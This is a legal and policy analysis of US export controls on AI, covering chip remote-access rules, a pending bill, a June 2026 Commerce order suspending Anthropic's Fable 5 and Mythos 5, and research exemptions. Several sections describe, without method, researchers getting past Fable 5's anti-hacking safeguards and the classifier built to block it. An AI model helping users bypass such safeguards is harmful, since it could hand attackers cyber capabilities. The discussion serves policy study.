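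Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's computing power. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold, as do five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system. The 2025 framework would have let a single customer import more than twice the threshold amount in a year without a licence.

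The new threshold shifts the focus from the largest models to far smaller projects, such as adapting an existing model or running one for many users. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million units equal 750,000 trillion operations a second. Hardware running constantly at that peak would take a little over four years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the old control on weights began.

BIS regulates the remote use of chips through the hardware, which is plainly subject to the EAR, rather than by declaring that renting out a chip is an export. It makes the customer's remote use a forbidden end use of the chip unless BIS licenses it. The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand bought its chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS counts the change of use as an in-country transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that were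 already serving such customers have 90 days to get one, according to the National Law Review (2026), and officials decide applications case by case.

Chip sellers must obtain information on how a data centre screens its clients, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough, the law presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt before going ahead. The rule also covers some indirect access. For example, computing power counts towards the total if a data centre rents it to an Indonesian company that uses it to train AI models for a Chinese company or to supply that company with models. The one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, and the exporter must report those to BIS.

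BIS also announced that it reads an older rule more broadly than many had. Since October 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The bureau says this has always covered chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, and that firms that broke the rule should report themselves. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, relaying a CNBC report, says Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

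As a way to review military AI, the control is broad but has gaps. It depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing it rents, so the same licence requirement applies to a Chinese game studio and a Chinese missile designer. It does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It also does not cover model weights, so although a Chinese company may be unable to rent 800 H100s in Malaysia to train a model, an American developer could often send it the weights of a finished one without a licence. The main obstacle would be the developer's reluctance to give away a valuable product.

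The rule may also exceed BIS's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads it as regulating the service of providing computing power, which BIS had said since 2009 was not subject to the EAR. Where someone ships chips intending a forbidden use, BIS can reasonably respond that end-use controls on exports are decades old. Its case looks weaker where a foreign data centre already owns its chips and takes on a new client. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought it needed new legislation.

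### The Remote Access Security Act

That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would add remote access to the activities the government can regulate under the Export Control Reform Act, which already include exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Remote access would mean that a foreign person uses an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location than the item's. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy.

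The bill's sponsors were thinking mainly of chips, but its wording is much wider. Items in the United States are under US jurisdiction, so the government could regulate access to American data centres, which the November rule does not cover. The wording could plausibly extend to a model on an American server as well. If it does, BIS could require a licence for prompting that model without having to show that anyone had exported anything. The bill itself imposes no controls, so BIS would still have to write rules on which items, users and uses need a licence. A Senate version gives some idea of what the rules might cover, since it mentions access for training AI models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations.

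The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) records, and a companion bill from senators of both parties went to the Senate Banking Committee. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. If it does not act before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to start again.

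Part of its content could become law sooner through the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to attach chip restrictions to that bill. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

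## The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict access to an AI model for the first time. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although neither was on a control list. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

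### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

Ten days before the order, the government had chosen a voluntary approach. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It required agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), the scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Agencies had until 1 August to set it up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

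Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, long before that deadline. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat those safeguards before the launch.

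Duncan (2026), in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions*, reports that officials had recently considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos. They held off when Anthropic withdrew that access. Then Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told the government that its researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Politico reporting summarised by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

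Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the letter's main requirement that, until further notice, Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or any foreign person. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply, but not why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

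Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a notice from BIS that one company now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without a published rule or public comment period, and the government does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular parties in China that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Broader public restrictions often follow. Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

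The letter to Anthropic applied this familiar tool much more broadly, to every foreign national in the world. It was also unusual in covering foreigners inside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had generally exempted deemed exports from its controls on emerging technology because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

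Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The annex listed more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export controls.

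Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly. Although it no longer needed a licence, the company was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, in the United States and abroad, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials therefore kept some influence over who received the model.

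### Two accounts of the danger

The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, making a cyber weapon usable. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said that the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the control once the company had fixed the fault.

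Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It said the software flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. The company did not think this justified withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It called the order a misunderstanding, and its statement that evening did not mention a request to withdraw the model.

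Two weeks later Anthropic published the results of its own tests, in which several less capable models, including its older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic named, including the small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable gave anyone an ability they could not already get elsewhere.

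The two accounts are partly about different things. Sacks was concerned that someone had got past the barrier between Fable and the hacking skills of Mythos, whereas Anthropic tested what the researchers obtained once they were past it. A bypass is worrying even if the first person to use it obtains nothing harmful, because the next person may obtain more. Anthropic replies that its safeguards deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that this technique only got requests within that margin through. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no technique that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities.

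On the evidence available, Anthropic has the better argument about the Amazon report. It named the models it had compared, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its view that officials had overstated the threat. The government published no technical findings. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, and officials may have had intelligence they could not publish. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That report has a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

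Export controls were an odd remedy for the danger Sacks described. A flaw in Fable's safeguards would help an American criminal as much as a foreign spy, but the letter restricted only foreigners. Americans also lost access because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. If it can sort users by nationality in future, a similar order would leave the model available to every American.

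### The legal case for the order

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds. One was the EAR's control on items for military-intelligence agencies in certain countries. The other was the provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). To justify stopping ordinary foreign customers from using the models, the government would have had to establish five things:

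1. The models are items that Commerce can control.
2. Giving someone access to a model is an export or a release of it.
3. A rule about military intelligence in named countries can support a worldwide licence requirement.
4. Section 4817 lets Commerce impose an interim control on these models by letter.
5. The exemption for published material does not apply.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In this context, "technology" means information about another item, and the law firm notes that the letter did not identify one.

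This objection is weaker than it looks because the military-intelligence control applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on a list. Unpublished weights in the United States are probably such items, and Rozenshtein considers them the best fit for export law. But a control on weights does not affect ordinary users, who never receive them.

The government therefore had to treat access as equivalent to receiving the model. That contradicts BIS's earlier guidance on cloud computing, which Mayer Brown notes was still on the bureau's website. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Commerce might defend its position by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. On this argument, access lets a rival take the model's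 abilities bit by bit.

The essay replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though programmers can extract source code from it with a lot of work, so the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model count as a release either. Distillation also takes a very large number of queries, so it is a better reason to limit heavy automated use than to stop a student in Toronto from asking for help with an essay.

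Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that an answer helping someone build tools for cyberattacks can itself be controlled technology. The user clearly receives the answer, so this theory avoids the question of whether access to a model is a release. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce could then defend a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, by claiming that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which was in dispute.

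The pending Remote Access Security Act also suggests that BIS lacked power over remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

If access is not an export, the letter may not have required Anthropic to do as much as it did. The sentence Bloomberg quoted requires a licence to export or transfer the models but does not mention prompts. A company willing to take the risk could have kept serving foreign customers and argued that it was exporting nothing. Few companies would try this under threat of criminal penalties, particularly after officials had made clear by telephone what they wanted. Commerce could therefore stop foreign access in practice without first settling whether the law allowed it to.

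The order's worldwide scope is just as hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule concerns agencies of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to fears about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government's best answer is that the rule also covers the risk of diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through someone else. For example, a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Portugal without Anthropic noticing.

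This answer is weak because it would apply to almost any online product. If the chance of a false identity is enough to require a licence for the whole world, the rule's list of countries no longer limits anything. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block users in the named countries and check large accounts elsewhere. Lutnick's second letter narrowed the order somewhat by approving particular organisations.

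Section 4817 is a firmer basis for acting by letter, since it lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence before any regulation is published. The dispute is over what Commerce must do first. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026), a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the required interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology. If that process must come before an interim control, Commerce probably skipped a step, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Commerce acted. If an interim control is meant to protect the country while the process runs, Commerce would be expected to act that early. But it would then have had to begin the process, and it lifted the control after 18 days without publishing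 a rule.

Anthropic also had a possible defence under the EAR's exemption for published software, which the Harvard Law Review essay calls "a plausible out". Anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so if access to the model counted as a release of the software, Anthropic had already released it to the general public. The government could not easily reply that users received only Fable's answers, because then there would have been no export to license. The defence would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

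The government's authority was strongest over foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights, since releasing weights to them was probably a deemed export. It was weakest over foreign customers, who made up most of the people affected. But the second letter let those employees work with Mythos 5 while foreign consumers still had no access to Fable 5.

No court ruled on these arguments. Legion, a legal technology company that had built its product on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and two other statutes. Legion also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order to suspend the restriction during the case. Legion voluntarily dropped the suit once the restriction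 was gone, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July. Anthropic itself chose to negotiate. The government can therefore make the same claims again, and its opponents have no ruling to cite.

### The order as a review

The order did not go to the other departments that help BIS review licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency process as licences (S&P Global, 2026). The departments that know the most about weapons and foreign armies therefore had no formal part in a decision that was based on a military-intelligence rule.

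Kessler denied that the order resulted from a phone call and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done this evaluation, Kessler said the work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

CAISI's part in the decision remains unclear because no evaluation has been published. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it did not say when the tests took place. If CAISI held this opinion of the old safeguards before 12 June, Lutnick overrode the government's own testers or did not ask them. If it reached the opinion later, the order came before the examination that should have informed it. Kessler's account could still be correct if CAISI's earlier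 assessment concerned Fable's underlying hacking ability and not its safeguards.

As a result of the talks, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the change did little to limit what an attacker could obtain. It did restore the separation between Fable and Mythos that officials were worried about.

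Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate serious failures of its safeguards and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
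- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Early access is the most important of these as a review because it moves the examination ahead of the release and puts technical staff in charge of it. It is also broader than an export control, since testers can look for dangers that Americans pose to each other, which a licensing officer has no reason to consider.

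The government's ability to enforce these promises is less certain. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments in more general terms: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters quote Lutnick's warning that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for this and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

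Anthropic had to comply the same evening with an order that contained no reasons. A firm that applies to export a gravity meter has more protection, because BIS explains a refusal as far as security allows, and the firm can respond and appeal. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but a licence covers particular recipients, which is impractical for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Approving customers by name suited Mythos 5 much better, and the annex to the second letter worked much like a licence for them.

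The need for speed is the best defence of the government's method, but it justifies only the first few days of secrecy. If a model really could help foreign intelligence services break into American networks, waiting for several departments to comment would be reckless. Once the models were offline, however, officials could have published their reasons with the dangerous details removed. The House members asked for the technical evaluations and the criteria for lifting the control. When Lutnick lifted it, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was still unclear what had changed officials' minds.

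There was no agreed way to judge how serious a failure of safeguards is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft one. The current proposal scores a technique on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. The scale would be more useful if an outside tester such as CAISI applied it, because developers would otherwise be scoring their own products. As Mayer Brown suggests, BIS could also publish a technical threshold for models of concern in the holding series it used for geospatial software in 2020. Other developers would then know in advance whether a model was likely to need a licence.

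### Later models

In the same month, the government asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June the company released the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the process the company considered optimal. There was no known export-control order against OpenAI, but the company had just seen the government issue one on Anthropic's models.

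When a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the executive order's pathway. The disclaimer in section 3(c) does not prevent BIS from using those tools, because it states only that the section itself creates no power to require licences, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers that agencies already have. A developer can decline the review, but it then risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

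No such letter about a later model is publicly known. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions no other model under export controls, even in its 14 October update. This is reasonable evidence that no other letter was sent, but not proof, since is-informed letters are private and a company that complied quietly might never attract attention. Anthropic's letter became known because it forced a popular product offline.

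The 31 July version of that report, summarised by MeriTalk, listed several options for Congress: more oversight, new legislation, or waiting for the courts to resolve the disputes between Anthropic and the government. Waiting is unlikely to settle the export question. Anthropic's own lawsuits concern the Pentagon's separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The only known challenge to the June order ended when Legion withdrew.

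## The exemptions for published and fundamental research

The EAR do not apply to published information or to the results of fundamental research, and these two exemptions cover most university work on AI. A professor in Michigan can usually explain an unpublished image-recognition method to a Chinese doctoral student, then email the draft paper to reviewers in Beijing, without seeking US government approval. Without the exemptions, the conversation could be a deemed export and the email would be an ordinary export. The exemptions depend on how openly researchers share their work, and ordinarily not on its possible military uses.

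### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting militarily useful science from university laboratories. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities and open scientific communication.

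The Reagan administration cited that conclusion in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over the results of federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the funding agency must classify them. The agency must consider classification before it awards the money, so researchers should know at the start whether their work will be secret.

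The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied science whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

NSDD-189 is still in force, but it does not by itself exempt a researcher from a licence requirement. It covers only federally funded work, and it rules out restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned at the time that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. In practice, a researcher's protection comes from the wording of the export regulations.

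### The tests in the regulations

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published once somebody has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example through a journal, a public library, an open conference or a website that anyone can visit. In the 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the section also allows an author who intends to make a manuscript public to send it to co-authors, editors and reviewers in any country, to conference organisers, and to other people doing fundamental research. Without this provision, scientists might need a licence to submit a paper to a foreign journal.

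Section 734.8 covers research at an earlier stage, when there may be no manuscript. Its text, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics that meets two conditions:

1. Researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and share them broadly.
2. The researchers on the project have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

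The results are then outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it, and a large segment of academic research qualifies. Unlike NSDD-189, section 734.8 does not require federal funding, and it applies to companies too.

The ITAR have a narrower exemption, which covers fundamental research only at accredited American universities, so a company laboratory cannot use it. Oklahoma State University tells its staff that university research loses the exemption if the researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the US government funds the work and specific controls on access and dissemination apply to it. Unlike the EAR, the ITAR do not list any kinds of review that a sponsor may carry out without affecting the exemption.

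A university group can do open research on a military subject. If it studies how drones might fly in formation, accepts no restrictions and publishes what it learns, its findings can be public-domain information under the ITAR, even though the munitions list covers swarming flight controls. It would still need approval to send a working flight controller to a foreign laboratory.

### What ends the exemption

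A research group can lose the exemption through a contract that its members have barely read. There are four common ways to do so:

- **Giving a sponsor the right to approve publication.** A sponsor may check a draft for proprietary information that it supplied, or hold it back briefly to protect a patent. It may not decide whether the results appear.
- **Accepting a bar on foreign participants.** Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its researchers that a project does not qualify if they have accepted limits on team members' citizenship.
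- **Making a side agreement on secrecy.** The test is whether researchers have accepted a restriction, and it does not matter where they accepted it. If a professor promises a company by email to keep some test results confidential, that promise can end the exemption for those results even if the university's own contract allows publication.
- **Deciding to keep the results.** Once a researcher, institution or company chooses to hold technology or software back as proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR.

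Some government involvement does not affect the exemption. A general reminder in a grant that export laws apply is not a restriction. Researchers can volunteer their work for review by the US government, and BIS still regards it as intended for publication if they release it in line with the outcome. A developer that lets federal testers examine a model before posting the weights could therefore argue that it has kept the exemption. If a restriction expires, the results qualify again.

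Researchers who lose the exemption have to check whether they need a licence, as a company would. Most AI code is not on any control list, so a group that has promised secrecy to a sponsor can usually keep sharing code with its Chinese students without a licence. Losing the exemption is much riskier for military work, because the ITAR are stricter.

### Results and inputs

The exemption covers researchers' findings, but it does not extend to controlled technology or software released to them for the work, according to *Fundamental Research*, guidance from SLAC, a US national laboratory. If a defence contractor lends a university a radar design so that students can train a model to interpret the radar's signals, the design remains controlled. A foreign student may be free to discuss the finished model but not to open the design.

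Equipment is also outside the exemption. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* says export controls still apply to physical items involved in a project or resulting from it. A group that publishes every detail of a new drone can email the paper to a colleague in Turkey, but it has to check the rules before shipping the drone or lending a server full of advanced chips to a partner university abroad.

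The division between knowledge and tools suits AI less well than it suits chemistry or aeronautics, where the paper and the apparatus are clearly separate. A trained model is both a research result and a working tool that anyone can copy at no cost. If the researchers publish the weights, the exemption covers both the knowledge and the tool.

### An open university project and a closed company model

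Suppose a university group trains a model to find vehicles in public satellite photographs. Some of the students are from China and Iran, the group's funding comes with no conditions, and the group plans to post its paper, code and weights. Everything the students learn from the project is a result of fundamental research, so the group needs no licence under the EAR to include them, even if the software would otherwise match an entry on the control list. This is true even though an army might use the model to look for trucks.

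If two of the students start a company, the weights become subject to the EAR when the group decides to give them to the company instead of posting them. The rule applies "once a decision is made", so earlier conversations with the Iranian student do not appear to become violations retroactively. But a laboratory that is undecided about commercial use for months will find it hard to show which rule applied on a given day.

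If a company publishes a paper about a new model but keeps the weights proprietary, the paper is exempt. The weights, if they count as technology or software, are subject to the EAR, as are any training methods the company leaves out of the paper. If employees need a manager's permission to publish, then on a strict reading even the material intended for the paper is not exempt until the manager agrees, because employees are not yet free to publish it.

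Since BIS removed its entry for advanced model weights, whether closed weights are subject to the EAR usually makes little practical difference. It still matters if officials want to act against a particular model, because the EAR's end-use controls and BIS's is-informed letters apply only to items subject to the EAR. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department could not plausibly have claimed power over the weights of Fable 5 if Anthropic had already posted them for anyone to download.

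Many releases are only partly open. If a developer sends weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass the file on, the weights are probably not published, because the developer has restricted further distribution. The case is less clear when a licence lets anyone copy the weights but forbids military use. Such a licence restricts use but not distribution, and the test in section 734.7 mentions only restrictions on distribution, so the stronger argument is that the weights are published.

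BIS has also made exceptions to the publication rule for files it considered dangerous enough. Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets extra conditions. Since 2020, files that let a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool make a gun have also remained subject to the EAR after being posted online, if they are ready for a machine to use (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024 edition). Model weights are also ready for a machine to use, so officials who wanted to control open models would have a precedent for drafting such a rule. However, BIS excluded published weights altogether in its 2025 framework for AI.

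### A defence contract and two foreign students

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison over research he did with graduate students. The Sixth Circuit's opinion in his appeal, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), gives the fullest account of how a university project can fall under the ITAR.

Roth was an expert on plasma, an electrically charged gas. He owned a small share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company where his former student Daniel Sherman was a principal. In 2004 the company won a US Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices that could steer a small military drone by changing the airflow around it. In the first phase, the company would design the actuators, with Roth as a consultant. In the second phase, it would test them in a wind tunnel and then on a non-military aircraft.

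Sherman told Roth that the Air Force would pay from "6.2" funds, a Pentagon budget category for applied research. Roth knew that this implied export controls, and he later signed a subcontract that acknowledged the controls on the second phase. The contract and the subcontract incorporated rules that barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless proposed two of his graduate assistants for the second phase, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese citizen. Sherman objected to Dai, so they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without access to it. But the *Government's Trial Brief* from the U.S. Attorney's Office states that the company, with Roth's consent, told Bonds in about July 2005 to start sharing his weekly reports with Dai, and that Bonds emailed him every one from then on. That autumn the company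 installed a Force Stand, an instrument built to measure the actuators' thrust, in the university laboratory. Dai used it routinely, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it several times.

The arrangement came to light in the spring of 2006, when Roth wanted Nourgostar to take over from Dai, who was about to graduate. Roth told Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer, that the project was military but that its subject was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming lecture trip to China. Roth took a printed weekly report, a memory stick with more reports, and a laptop holding a proposal to the Pentagon's research agency that included controlled information from Boeing. In China, he had Dai email a draft paper containing project data to him through a Chinese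 professor's account. According to the trial brief, customs officers who searched him on his return also found a printout of Witherspoon's warning.

A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 counts of exporting defence articles and services without a licence. According to the Justice Department, the judge sentenced him to four years in prison followed by two years of supervised release. The Sixth Circuit upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal that October (Export Law Blog, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal*, 2011).

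On appeal Roth argued that the data could not be a defence article, because the project was going to test the actuators on a commercial aircraft first and he had left before anyone fitted them to any aircraft. The judges replied that the ITAR cover every stage of a defence project, including research and development, and that this project qualified because its final goal was to put the actuators on military drones. They also held that prosecutors had to prove only that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, not that he knew the items were on the munitions list. It made no difference that nobody had opened the files on the laptop or the memory stick in China.

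The Sixth Circuit did not interpret the exemption for fundamental research, so the case is not a precedent on its limits. It does show that a plan to publish may offer little protection once a contract restricts the work. The draft paper that Dai emailed to China was meant for an aerospace conference or journal, but the State Department certified it as technical data, and it became the basis for some of the charges. If Roth had invoked the exemption, it probably would not have applied, because of the contract's restrictions on data and foreign nationals.

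An AI project could follow the same pattern. Imagine that a university helps a contractor write software for military drone swarms and tests it on toy quadcopters. If the contract restricts access, the notes that students post in a shared chat channel may be technical data from the first week, even though the laboratory has no weapons. Another group in the same building could study very similar mathematics with students from any country if its grant had no such restrictions.

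Roth's case is a limited guide for other academics, because his company partners and the university's export officer had warned him, and the contract itself contained a warning. The trial judge told the jury that a mistake, or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful, was not enough for a conviction. A professor who misjudges an ambiguous AI project is therefore in a much better position than one who goes ahead despite explicit warnings.

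### Encryption code and free speech

Unlike Roth, who broke the conditions of a defence contract, Daniel Bernstein had no such contract and wanted only to publish his own work. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions that translated the code almost line by line. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. It told him that Snuffle was a munition and he needed a licence for all three, although it later dropped this requirement for the paper. Encryption had long been a military matter, and the government wanted to keep reading foreign communications.

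Bernstein sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. President Clinton meanwhile moved non-military encryption from the ITAR to the Commerce Department's EAR, but the judge found those rules unconstitutional too.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard they thought "little better than no constraint at all". They also objected that no time limit applied once a case went to the President, and that no court could review the final decision. The panel rejected the idea that the rules were milder because they restricted only exports,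 since the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak rather than the right of foreigners to hear him.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew that panel opinion the same year and agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules on open-source encryption, and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein continued to argue that the rules were too strict, but in 2003 the judge who had twice ruled for him decided that he no longer had standing to sue.

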